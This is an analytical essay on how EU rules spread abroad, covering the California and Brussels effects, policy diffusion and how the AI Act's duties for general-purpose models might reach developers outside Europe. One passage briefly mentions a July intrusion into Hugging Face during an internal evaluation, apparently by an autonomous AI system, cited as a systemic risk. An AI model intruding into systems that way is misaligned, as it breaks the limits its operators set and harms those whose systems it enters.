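Rival countries have to agree on a text before it becomes an ISO or IEC standard, but a government with a large market can sometimes change how foreign companies behave without anyone else's agreement. Companies that want to sell there must follow its rules, and they may find it cheapest to follow them everywhere.

### Vogel's California effect

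The political scientist David Vogel described this process in his 1995 book *Trading Up* and called it the California effect. California has a large market and strict environmental rules, so carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell there, and economies of scale gave them a reason to sell the same cars in other states. Vogel contrasted such cases with the race to the bottom that many critics of free trade expected, in which governments weaken their rules to attract business.

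Companies that meet a strict rule abroad can also help spread it by lobbying for it at home. In the 1980s, Germany pressed the European Community to tighten its limits on car exhaust, partly because the public was worried about acid rain. Another reason, as Perkins and Neumayer (2010) explain in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, was that German carmakers exported heavily to the United States and could already meet its stricter limits. Tighter European limits gave them an advantage over some European rivals, at least for a while.

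### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the article, argues that market forces alone can make one government's rule global only if five conditions hold.

| Condition | Why it matters | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Leaving must cost exporters more than adjusting | American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on scrapped cars hardly affected them |
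| Regulatory capacity | Officials must be able to write workable rules and punish violations | EU members have kept control of corporate tax |
| Strict rules | A product that meets the strictest rule can usually be sold under laxer ones | The United States adopted stricter corporate-governance rules than the EU in 2002 |
| Targets that cannot easily leave | Companies cannot escape a consumer rule by relocating, because the consumers stay | Traders could move elsewhere if the EU taxed financial transactions |
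| Products that are costly to split by region | Otherwise companies will make a special version for the EU | A website can show a notice only to European visitors |

The first four conditions let the EU impose its rule on foreign companies that sell in Europe. The rule spreads beyond Europe only if the fifth also holds. The EU market also has to be large relative to a company's sales elsewhere. Korean and Japanese carmakers had a strong presence in Europe, and they adjusted to the EU's rules on scrapped cars.

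Bradford distinguishes two effects. In the de facto Brussels Effect, companies follow EU rules in places where no law requires it. In the de jure effect, other governments adopt similar rules. Bradford expects the de facto effect to come first. Exporters that already bear the cost of EU rules then lobby their own governments to impose the same cost on competitors that sell only at home.

This theory conflicts with Drezner's, which predicts rival standards when great powers disagree. Bradford argues that if the five conditions hold, the stricter power's rule prevails even when they disagree. The laxer government could displace the EU's rule only by adopting an even stricter one.

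Drezner's example of rival standards, genetically modified crops, is a problem for Bradford's theory if it is meant to cover every strict EU rule. Bradford could reply that not all the theory's conditions held, because American farmers had a large market at home and could supply Europe separately. That reply is reasonable, but it is as open to circularity as Drezner's argument about adjustment costs unless someone estimates in advance how much it would cost to make separate versions of a product for different markets.

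### The firm's choice

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) breaks the de facto effect into two decisions. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU, and then whether to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too.

Suppose a company would earn *R* in the EU before paying for compliance. Developing a compliant product costs *C*, keeping a separate EU version costs a further *D*, and applying EU rules elsewhere costs *W*, including any sales the company loses because customers there prefer the unregulated product.

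| Choice | Gain compared with leaving the EU |
|---|---|
| One compliant version everywhere | *R* − *C* − *W* |
| Separate EU version | *R* − *C* − *D* |
| Leave the EU | 0 |

The company pays *C* in both of the first two cases, so the choice between them depends only on whether *W* is smaller than *D*. It stays in the EU if *R* exceeds *C* plus the smaller of *W* and *D*.

Let *R* be $120 million, *C* $40 million and *D* $50 million. If applying EU rules elsewhere costs $30 million, the company gains $50 million by selling one version worldwide and $30 million by selling two, so it complies everywhere. If applying them elsewhere costs $80 million, it gains nothing from one version but still $30 million from two, so it sells two. If the cost is $30 million but the company earns only $60 million in the EU, it would lose $10 million with one version and $30 million with two, so it leaves the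 EU market.

In this model, the size of the EU market affects whether a company stays there, but not whether it makes a separate version for other markets. Sales outside the EU can affect that choice. If EU rules cost 3 percent of those sales, *W* is $30 million on sales of $1 billion, and *W* exceeds the $50 million cost of a separate version once sales pass about $1.67 billion. A company that grows quickly outside the EU may therefore stop applying EU rules there.

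This happens only with costs that rise with sales, such as the wages of content moderators. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 of them. A one-off change to a product's design costs the same however many people use it. *W* can even be negative if customers elsewhere take EU compliance as a sign of quality.

A company can also delay its European launch. Suppose it needs three months to work out how to comply, and would earn $120 million a year in the EU and $600 million elsewhere. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost it about $180 million, while delaying only the European launch would cost about $30 million. Europeans may then get the same product as everyone else, but later. A delay is therefore weaker evidence against the Brussels Effect than a permanently different version would be.

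### Evidence from cars and websites

The most systematic tests of Vogel's idea use car exhaust limits. Perkins and Neumayer graded developing countries' limits for new petrol cars from 0 to 4, according to how closely those limits matched successive European ones. They then measured how strict the limits were in the markets to which each country exported cars and parts, giving more weight to larger export markets.

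Their main analysis covers 1993 to 2008 and controls for fixed differences between countries and changes that affected every country in the same year. Countries that exported more to markets with strict limits tended to have stricter limits themselves. Foreign investment in a country's car industry was also associated with stricter limits. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied 129 countries over two decades and likewise attributed a race to the top to pressure from importing countries.

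These are associations, and the influence could partly run the other way. As Perkins and Neumayer acknowledge, a government may tighten its limits to help its carmakers export. But their design is much better than earlier ones that used a country's total trade, because exporting shoes to a country with clean cars doesn't give anyone a reason to build cleaner cars.

The car industry also complicates Bradford's sequence, in which companies comply first and governments follow. A cleaner car costs more to build and often needs better fuel, so an exporter may not be able to sell it profitably at home until the law changes. This gives the exporter a reason to lobby for that change. Siegmann and Anderljung found research showing this kind of lobbying for only one EU scheme, a voluntary one on environmental management, although it is common for American and Californian rules.

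Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* They used data on pollution control costs in each American state from 1977 to 1994, and found at best a minor role for California. Their measure covers pollution control in general, presumably much of it in factories. A factory in Ohio can sell its goods in California without meeting California's pollution limits, so the result limits Vogel's argument to rules on products more than it refutes it. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* introduces a collection of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, and reports that they found both stricter rules and continued differences between countries.

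Data protection rules are a closer comparison for AI than car rules are, because software is easier to adapt by region than a car. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018 and gives people rights over data that companies hold about them. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, which found that 58 percent of popular websites offered American users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. No general federal law required American sites to do this.

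The figure does not measure how much the GDPR changed what sites offer. Some sites may have offered these rights already, and others may have been preparing for a similar law that California passed in 2018. A better test would compare the same sites before and after the GDPR and check whether those with many European visitors changed more than those with few. Even if the GDPR accounts for the whole figure, 42 percent of the sites did not offer Americans both rights.

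Companies also offer different versions of a product in different markets when they can do so cheaply. In 2018 the EU changed its rules on driver assistance, and Tesla responded with a software update that restricted Autopilot only in Europe. By contrast, Google and Facebook applied the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech worldwide.

### Doubts about the mechanism and its legitimacy

The political scientists Abraham Newman and Elliot Posner argue that accounts like Bradford's often overestimate the EU's influence because they look mainly at the EU itself. In *Putting the EU in Its Place*, they argue that influence depends on how the EU's regulatory capacity compares with its rivals'. The EU shaped global debates on internet privacy because the United States had no comparable privacy regulator. In finance, the EU was at a disadvantage until the early 1990s, partly because oversight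 in Germany and Britain was fragmented.

The two theories predict different outcomes if the United States creates a capable AI regulator with looser rules than the EU's. Bradford would expect companies to keep following the EU's rules, since those would still be the strictest. Newman and Posner would expect the EU to lose some of its ability to export rules and to negotiate more with Washington.

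Other critics accept that companies follow EU rules abroad but deny that this makes the rules legitimate. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) objects to treating compliance as agreement with European values. Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and received a €1.2 billion fine under the GDPR in 2023, so it has good reason to comply whether or not its executives share those values.

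This criticism applies better to some of Bradford's later writing than to the original mechanism. *Exporting Standards* also says that companies would often prefer another rule and adjust reluctantly. It rejects the charge of "regulatory imperialism", arguing that the EU's influence abroad is mostly a by-product of building its own single market. That may be true of the EU's motives, but it does not fully answer Mei and Broyde, because people outside the EU cannot vote for the legislators whose rules affect them, whether or not those legislators intended the effect.

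### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act of 2024 applies to a general-purpose model if its provider puts it on the EU market, even if the provider has no office there. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights. The Act as adopted presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The 2026 amendment that delayed the high-risk rules left the duties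 for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq.

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, following the Code does not by itself guarantee compliance. The Code therefore gives companies less protection than a harmonised standard would.

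Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing systemic risks that sets out who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

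Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still subject to the Act and has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

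The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

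The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the Office now expects companies to have prepared. Requests for information are a preliminary step and are weak evidence of whether the Commission will fine a large developer.

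### Do the five conditions hold for frontier AI?

Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15 percent or more. Leaving a market of that size would be expensive for a developer with huge fixed costs, since each additional customer helps pay for a model it has already trained. But a developer that makes 85 percent of its sales elsewhere also has a strong reason not to let EU rules slow its launches there.

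*Regulatory capacity.* The AI Office has legal powers and access to specialists. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports it, with Alessandro Abate of Oxford University as lead scientific adviser. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

It is less certain whether the EU will use its powers against American companies. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Bradford thought foreign governments could do little to restrain the EU. If the Commission found serious violations by American developers but did not penalize them because of such threats, that would be evidence against this part of the theory.

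*Strict rules.* The EU's duties on frontier models are stricter than American federal legislation, because Congress has passed no comparable law. California's SB 53 partly overlaps with the EU's rules, which makes it harder to tell which law changed an American developer's conduct. China is stricter in some other respects, such as assessing many public AI services before release. A company that offered one product in all these markets might have to comply with the strictest parts of each law, a possibility Bradford also considers.

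A developer cannot escape the Act by moving its laboratory, because the duties depend on where it offers the model. But it can keep a model out of Europe or use it only inside the company. According to Soares, European regulators saw the July intrusion into Hugging Face as an example of the systemic risks that the Act addresses. However, the intrusion happened during an internal evaluation, and it is less clear how far the Act applies to a model not yet on the market.

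The condition that products be costly to split across markets holds for some of the Act's duties but not others, depending mainly on when in a model's development each duty takes effect.

### Duties in training and deployment

Siegmann and Anderljung compare the development of an AI system to a path that can fork. If a rule affects an early stage, such as the choice of training data, a company that wants two versions has to do every later step twice. If the rule affects a late stage, such as the user interface, the company can use the same model everywhere and change only the last step.

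Suppose applying a rule outside the EU would cost a developer $80 million. If a separate European version required a second training run costing $500 million, the developer would apply the rule everywhere. But if the European version required only a $5 million filter on the model's answers, the developer would use the filter in Europe and leave the product unchanged elsewhere. The table shows how this reasoning applies to several duties that a regulator might impose.

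| Duty | Stage | Can a developer confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave certain works out of the training data | Training | Only by training a second model |
| Protect the model from theft | Training onwards | No, because a thief could steal the same model from a data centre anywhere |
| Assign responsibility for risks | Whole company | With difficulty, if the same managers run the business worldwide |
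| Test for dangerous capabilities | Before release | The results apply everywhere, but extra safeguards need not |
| Block dangerous answers | Deployment | Yes, with a regional filter |
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | Deployment | Yes, with a notice for European users |

Rising training costs should strengthen the Brussels Effect for duties at the top of the table. GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, and later frontier models have cost far more. Training a separate model for Europe has therefore become much less attractive, while adding a notice or a filter is still cheap.

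Company-wide duties can also spread because extending them abroad costs little. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system under the draft Act would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A frontier developer would save almost nothing by running a different system outside Europe.

Whether a rule spreads abroad depends as much on how the regulator writes the duty as on its subject. If a rule requires only that a model not help European users build weapons, a developer can comply with a filter or a little further training for a European version. If the rule instead requires the developer to remove dangerous material from the training data, the change affects every user. The second rule would spread further, but it might not be better, because it would be harder to correct if it made models less useful without making them safer.

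Testing falls in between. A developer could discover a danger while complying with EU law and fix it only for European users. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that courts elsewhere might ask why it had left a known fault in place. That risk would encourage developers to fix the fault worldwide, but they point out that it also gives companies a reason to keep their European products separate, so that a fault found in them is not obviously present in versions sold elsewhere.

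Open-weight models are harder to split into EU and non-EU versions, even at the deployment stage, because the developer does not control the copies people download. The developer can release one model that meets EU rules, or try to keep the model out of Europe through its licence, though a licence will not stop everyone.

### The 2022 predictions

Siegmann and Anderljung made their predictions when the AI Act was still a draft that did not specifically regulate general-purpose models. The table compares their main predictions of a de facto effect, and the assumption about American law behind those predictions, with the situation in December 2026.

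| Prediction in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will probably apply some duties for general-purpose models worldwide, if the Act covers these models and compliance requires early changes | The Act covers them, but there is little direct evidence that it has changed conduct outside the EU |
| Companies will probably apply new rules for medical devices worldwide, and perhaps those for worker-management software | Too early to judge, because these duties do not begin until 2027 and 2028 |
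| Duties to disclose AI will have a weaker effect, because they are easy to confine to Europe | Too early to judge, because the duties began only in August 2026 |
| The United States is unlikely to adopt stricter rules than the EU | Correct so far for federal legislation |

Making the first prediction before ChatGPT's release was perceptive. French negotiators had proposed duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022, but the outcome was still open. However, the prediction that "some" duties would spread is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't name a duty, a company or a date.

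Help Net Security reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. This number is not evidence for or against a Brussels Effect, because we cannot tell from a signature whether a company labels such content for users outside Europe. Comparing the same chatbot's notices in Paris and Chicago would be an easy and fairly direct test.

### What developers have done

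Developers have already delayed releases in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns. This case fits the delay in the worked example better than a permanent split.

In 2024 Meta went further and used its licence for Llama 3.2 to withhold the versions that could process images from individuals and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained these versions. Meta had complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main concern was whether the GDPR allowed it to train on Europeans' data. It kept part of its product out of the EU market rather than apply the European rule everywhere or train a second model.

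Both cases concern data protection and predate the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. They show that developers will treat Europe differently when compliance is uncertain or slow, but they don't show how developers will respond to the Act's safety duties. If a developer offers a model in Europe, the duty to protect that model from theft would be much harder to limit to Europe than a restriction on who may download it.

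The best evidence that the safety duties reach beyond Europe is that the companies that signed the Code manage risks for their models as a whole. But several of them had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so the Code may have recorded what they were already doing. This is a Brussels Effect only if the EU's rules made them do more than that.

One way to find out is to compare each company's framework before and after it signed, looking for items the Code required that the company had not already adopted, such as the four risk responsibilities. The next step would be to check whether the company also applied those items to models it did not offer in Europe. Meta could serve as a comparison because it refused to sign. If its framework changed in the same way as the signatories' frameworks, the Code was probably not the main cause, although the Act still could be, since it binds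 Meta too.

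## How governments copy one another's rules

Bradford expects lobbying by exporters to be a large part of the reason other governments copy EU rules. Researchers who study policy diffusion, in which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it, consider a wider range of reasons.

### Four mechanisms

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguish four mechanisms of policy diffusion in their introduction to a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy. Each implies a different pattern of which governments adopt a policy, when, and after which others.

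| Mechanism | Who adopts | When | After whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Countries that depend on a powerful state or organisation | When it applies pressure | The powerful state, or whichever policy it favours |
| Competition | Countries that want the same customers or investors | Soon after a rival adopts | Economic rivals of similar standing |
| Learning | Countries that can see evidence from abroad | Once results are visible | Countries where the policy seems to have worked |
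| Emulation | Countries that want to belong to a group or follow expert opinion | Once the policy is respectable, whatever its results | Admired countries and cultural peers |

Coercion includes financial pressure as well as force. For example, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may make a loan conditional on selling state companies, or an international body may blacklist a country with lax banking rules. To demonstrate coercion, a researcher has to show who applied the pressure, that they wanted the policy, and that the adopters depended on them. Even then the adopters may have been willing, since some governments take IMF loans because they want an outsider to impose conditions. *Policy Diffusion* distinguishes coercion from the other three mechanisms, in which governments react to one another's choices without anyone enforcing adoption.

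Competition between governments should matter only for policies that affect trade or investment fairly soon, because few politicians will give up a rule they like for a benefit in twenty years. Competition can spread even a policy that doesn't work, as long as investors believe it does.

Learning means that evidence from abroad changes what a government believes. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a new safety law works. If the law works, a country that adopts it has an 80 percent chance of seeing fewer accidents. If it doesn't, the country still has a 30 percent chance of seeing fewer accidents through luck. If accidents fall in one country that adopts the law, the government should raise its estimate to 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 64 percent. If they don't fall, it should lower its estimate to 16 percent. A government that was merely emulating would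 count the country as an adopter in either case.

Emulation can lead governments to adopt policies they cannot carry out. David Strang and Patricia Chang found that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues think this may reflect the strength of the international norm more than bad faith.

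### Similar laws without copying

Two governments may pass similar laws because the same event alarmed both. Many countries began drafting AI rules after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they might have done so even if none had known what the others were doing. Researchers therefore start by assuming that governments decide independently, then look for patterns that this assumption can't explain.

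The usual method is to measure the ties between countries. For country *i* in year *t*, a researcher calculates its exposure to earlier adopters:

*E*ᵢₜ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *A*ⱼ,ₜ₋₁

Here *A* is 1 if country *j* had adopted the policy by the previous year and 0 if it had not, and *w* is the strength of the tie between the two countries. If countries that have adopted the policy account for 60 percent of one country's trade and 5 percent of another's, the first country's exposure is 0.6 and the second's is 0.05. Diffusion through trade would give the first country a reason to adopt sooner than the second, while a shock that affects all countries equally would not.

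Researchers can test different mechanisms by changing the weights, for example by using similar exports to test for competition and a common language to test for emulation. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons used this approach to study treaties that protect foreign investors. They found that developing countries were much more likely to sign when their main competitors had signed. Countries that used IMF resources also signed more often. The study found some evidence of learning, but none of emulation through shared region, language or colonial history.

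A weakness of the method is that closely tied countries often experience the same shocks. A scandal in one country may alarm neighbours that share its language and newspapers, even if the first country's government does nothing. Measuring exposure a year earlier helps establish the order of events but doesn't remove this problem.

### How ISO 9000 certificates spread

*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) applied this kind of analysis to ISO 9000, the family of quality-management standards that includes ISO 9001. Although firms, not governments, adopted these standards, the study is useful because it measured several kinds of tie at once.

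The standards were based on a British one, and in September 1993 British firms held 28,096 of the world's 46,571 certificates. By December 1998 the world total had risen to 271,847 and Britain's share had fallen from 60 to 22 percent. Certification cost a firm $187,000 on average, and researchers disagreed about whether it improved performance, so efficiency alone did not obviously explain its spread.

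The sample covers 85 countries from 1993 to 1998, with 468 yearly observations. These countries held 98 percent of all certificates. The study uses a statistical model for counts that compares each country with itself over time. It controls for factors including income, labour force size, EU membership and a steady time trend.

Guler and colleagues measured two kinds of trade tie. For the first, cohesion, they multiplied each partner's certificates by the square of that partner's share of the country's trade. A partner with 1,000 certificates and half the trade adds 250, while ten partners with 1,000 certificates and 5 percent of the trade each add 25 in total. For the second, role equivalence, they gave more weight to countries that import and export the same types of product as the country being studied, even if the two never trade with each other.

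The table converts the study's main estimates into the approximate change in a country's certificates when each measure is 10 percent higher.

| Measure in the previous year | Possible mechanism | Change in certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Government consumption as a share of the economy | Coercion by a large buyer | +4.5% |
| Foreign investment as a share of the economy | Coercion by multinational buyers | +3.6% |
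| Technical publications per person | Professional norms | No clear effect |
| Certificates in close trading partners | Coercion, norms or imitation | +7% |
| Certificates in countries with similar trade | Competition or learning | +1.4% |

The results support three of the study's four hypotheses, but not the one on technical knowledge. They are also hard to explain as a uniform worldwide fashion. When the analysis includes only the control variables, the number of certificates grows by about 59 percent each year. Adding all the explanatory measures reduces this time trend to about 7 percent, and it is no longer statistically significant.

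This evidence against a common shock is weaker than it looks. Certificates were increasing almost everywhere, so both trade measures rose over time and could partly reflect a worldwide trend. A separate control for each year would have been a stricter test. With ordinary regression, the effects of government consumption and similar trade were no longer significant.

The mechanisms also overlap. A firm may copy its trading partners because they insist on certificates or because it has seen certificates work. Guler and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot fully separate these reasons. Later work supports the role of buyers. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries, found evidence consistent with customers passing the practice on to foreign suppliers. *Uneven geographies of organizational practice* found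 more certificates in countries that exported to the EU, hosted multinationals or had European colonial ties.

### Norms and tipping points

The ISO study treats influence as working the same way throughout, but the reasons for adopting a rule may change as it becomes common. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the life cycle of a norm. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. Many others then follow because they want approval or legitimacy, a stage the paper calls a cascade. Finally, people take the norm for granted.

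A tipping point separates the first two stages. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it rarely comes before a third of all countries have adopted the norm. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights in the United States, 20 countries had given women the vote, about a third of those that existed. Another 48 did so in the next 20 years. Every country that did so before 1930 had faced strong pressure from a domestic suffrage movement, whereas later adopters often faced none.

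It also matters which states adopt a rule. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and 124 backed the Ottawa treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that Britain and France were important to the ban because they made landmines. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

The one-third figure is a rough generalisation from norms that mostly succeeded, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. A better test would include campaigns that failed, such as the temperance movement, which many suffrage campaigners also supported. The theory's most useful prediction is that domestic demand matters less as adoption spreads. If AI laws were cascading, governments would start passing them with little pressure from their own voters or companies.

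### The race to the bottom

Competition can also spread weaker rules. When several countries are equally strict, no company gains by moving between them. Once one country relaxes its rules, competing countries have a reason to follow. Critics expected such a race to the bottom to drive down taxes, social spending and environmental protection.

The evidence doesn't show a general race of this kind. Simmons and colleagues describe the findings on social spending as "decidedly mixed". They also describe a decade of research on whether open markets made taxes more regressive as inconclusive. Car exhaust limits became stricter in countries that exported to strict markets, the opposite of what such a race would produce. But governments do respond to rivals on some policies. Duane Swank attributed the spread of market-friendly corporate taxes after the American reform of 1986 mainly to competition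 for investment.

The difference depends partly on whether a rule applies where a company produces or where it sells. A company can escape a country's limits on factory emissions by moving its factory abroad, but the cars it sells in that country must still meet the limits there. By the same reasoning, rules on training AI models or building data centres are more exposed to a race to the bottom than rules on which models developers may sell to the public.

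### When a treaty requires the same standard

Governments may also adopt the same rule because a treaty requires them to. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must use any relevant international standard as a basis for it, including one that is nearly finished. A regulation that follows the standard and serves a recognised aim, such as health or safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

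A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, for instance because of climate, geography or a technological problem. Under another article, developing countries should not be expected to use standards that don't suit their needs.

The leading case concerned tinned fish. A European regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly around Europe. Peru exported a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. In a Japanese case note, *ＥＣの鰯の表示*, 松下 (2003) explains that a 1978 standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food-standards body, allowed sellers to call such fish "X sardines", where X could be a place or species name. The label had to follow local law and custom and not mislead buyers.

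Peru made several claims, but the first panel decided the case on Article 2.4 alone, according to *European Communities-Trade Description of Sardines*. On appeal in 2002, the European side argued that the Codex text did not count because the treaty covered only standards adopted by consensus. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, ruling that a recognised body's standard can qualify without consensus, according to InforMEA, a database on environmental treaties. The Appellate Body also held that Peru had to prove the standard was effective and appropriate, and found that Peru had done so. Because the European regulation contradicted the Codex standard, it could not have used that standard "as a basis".

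Such rulings give governments a reason to care about votes in standards bodies, since a standard they opposed may later restrict their own laws. A 2012 ruling on dolphin-safe tuna limited which bodies' standards count as international. *Tuna* (2012), a legal commentary, explains that the Appellate Body refused to treat the standard Mexico relied on as international because the body that issued it was not open to all WTO members. By that test, an AI standard from ISO and IEC would probably qualify, but guidance from the Frontier Model Forum probably would not.

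This channel differs from coercion because a weak country can use it against a strong one, as Peru did. It also produces similar laws without any government copying another, since they may all be following the same committee's text.

The agreement's effect on frontier AI is probably small for now. It covers goods, so it applies more clearly to software inside a medical device than to an online chatbot. Few international standards yet deal with frontier models, and a government could argue that a general management standard is inappropriate for preventing a catastrophe. Enforcement has also weakened. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has lacked the members it needs to hear appeals, so governments that lose a case can stall the ruling by appealing it.

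### AI laws in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI laws outside the United States and China. It is based on texts published by 30 July 2026 in the EU and nineteen countries or territories that have no frontier developer. It covers rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

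Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding requirement for developers to report serious incidents.

Governments that copy one another to look responsible without taking on the burden of strict regulation would adopt rules that cover similar topics but impose weak obligations. Governments with no frontier developer also have less power over how companies build models, so the same pattern could arise because they doubt they could enforce anything stronger than guidance.

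Differences in wording are some evidence that governments did not simply copy one another's rules, though they may have responded to the same warnings. Rules in four places address loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The United Arab Emirates states in its ethics guidance that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and whether someone can switch the system off. India recommends human approval for critical actions, and the EU's Code of Practice sets conditions for proceeding with a model. No two use the same threshold.

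Existing institutions also shaped the rules. Financial regulators in Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and South Korea all issued AI guidance, but Israel's came through anti-money-laundering controls and the Emirates' through consumer protection. Nearly four in five of the bodies identified in the mapping existed before they took on AI. If each country responded separately with the tools it already had, that would explain much of this.

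### South Korea, Japan, Chile and Switzerland

Foreign influence shows most clearly in particular provisions. The table compares four countries. Schwab and colleagues got the reasons from experts, not officials, and legislators did not necessarily consider and drop the provisions that are absent.

| | Closest foreign model | What is absent | Reason experts gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** | EU: a computing threshold, a power to designate models and binding duties on providers | A channel in the AI law for reporting serious incidents; any mention of weapons or loss of control | None reported |
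| **Japan** | Britain: government testing with companies' agreement | Binding duties on model developers | Companies treat ministry guidance as an instruction |
| **Chile** | EU: a bill with mandatory evaluation and outright bans | The EU's separate class of general-purpose models; incident reporting | None for the omissions; opposition and a change of government stalled the bill |
| **Switzerland** | None; it relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act | Nearly everything the mapping looked for | The EU's law already covers much of what it needs |

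South Korea's Framework Act and its implementing decree are the closest match to the EU's rules for advanced models. Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the mapping that both uses a computing threshold and lets officials designate a model. But California's law also has a computing threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't show which text South Korea's drafters followed. South Korea left incident reporting to voluntary guidance for financial companies, although a draft notice for operators of the most powerful systems was out for consultation in the summer of 2026.

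None of the five Japanese documents in the mapping is binding law, but a 2026 guideline on government purchasing requires suppliers to test generative AI before release and again after a major update. The Japanese expert said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Counting only binding laws would therefore underestimate how far Japan has adopted practices like those abroad.

A government can base a bill on a foreign law and still lack the majority to pass it, as Chile's AI bill seems to show. One expert described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act. Universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

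The EU's law seems to have made legislation less urgent in Switzerland, although most diffusion researchers expect a neighbour's law to make adoption more likely. If Swiss users get much of the protection anyway, their government can do without its own law. A study that counted only new laws would miss this influence.

The mapping shows little sign of American or Chinese influence, but Schwab and colleagues built its categories from EU, OECD and G7 texts, so they were more likely to notice features that came from those sources. Comparing each law's wording directly with Chinese and American texts would be a fairer test.

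African texts adapt the EU's rules more. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) compares the African Union's 2024 AI strategy with the EU's AI Act. The strategy shares some language with the Act but classifies risks differently, with separate categories for environmental harm and threats to African values. A 2023 Nigerian bill requires risk assessment but has no equivalent of the EU's risk levels.

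### Where learning and emulation cannot be told apart

Governments learn from one another's rules, in the strict sense, only when they can see the results. When the first countries borrowed from the EU's rules for general-purpose models, their drafters could not have known whether the European approach reduced harm or slowed innovation. South Korea promulgated its Framework Act in January 2025, seven months before the EU's duties on those models began, and Chile's bill dates from 2024.

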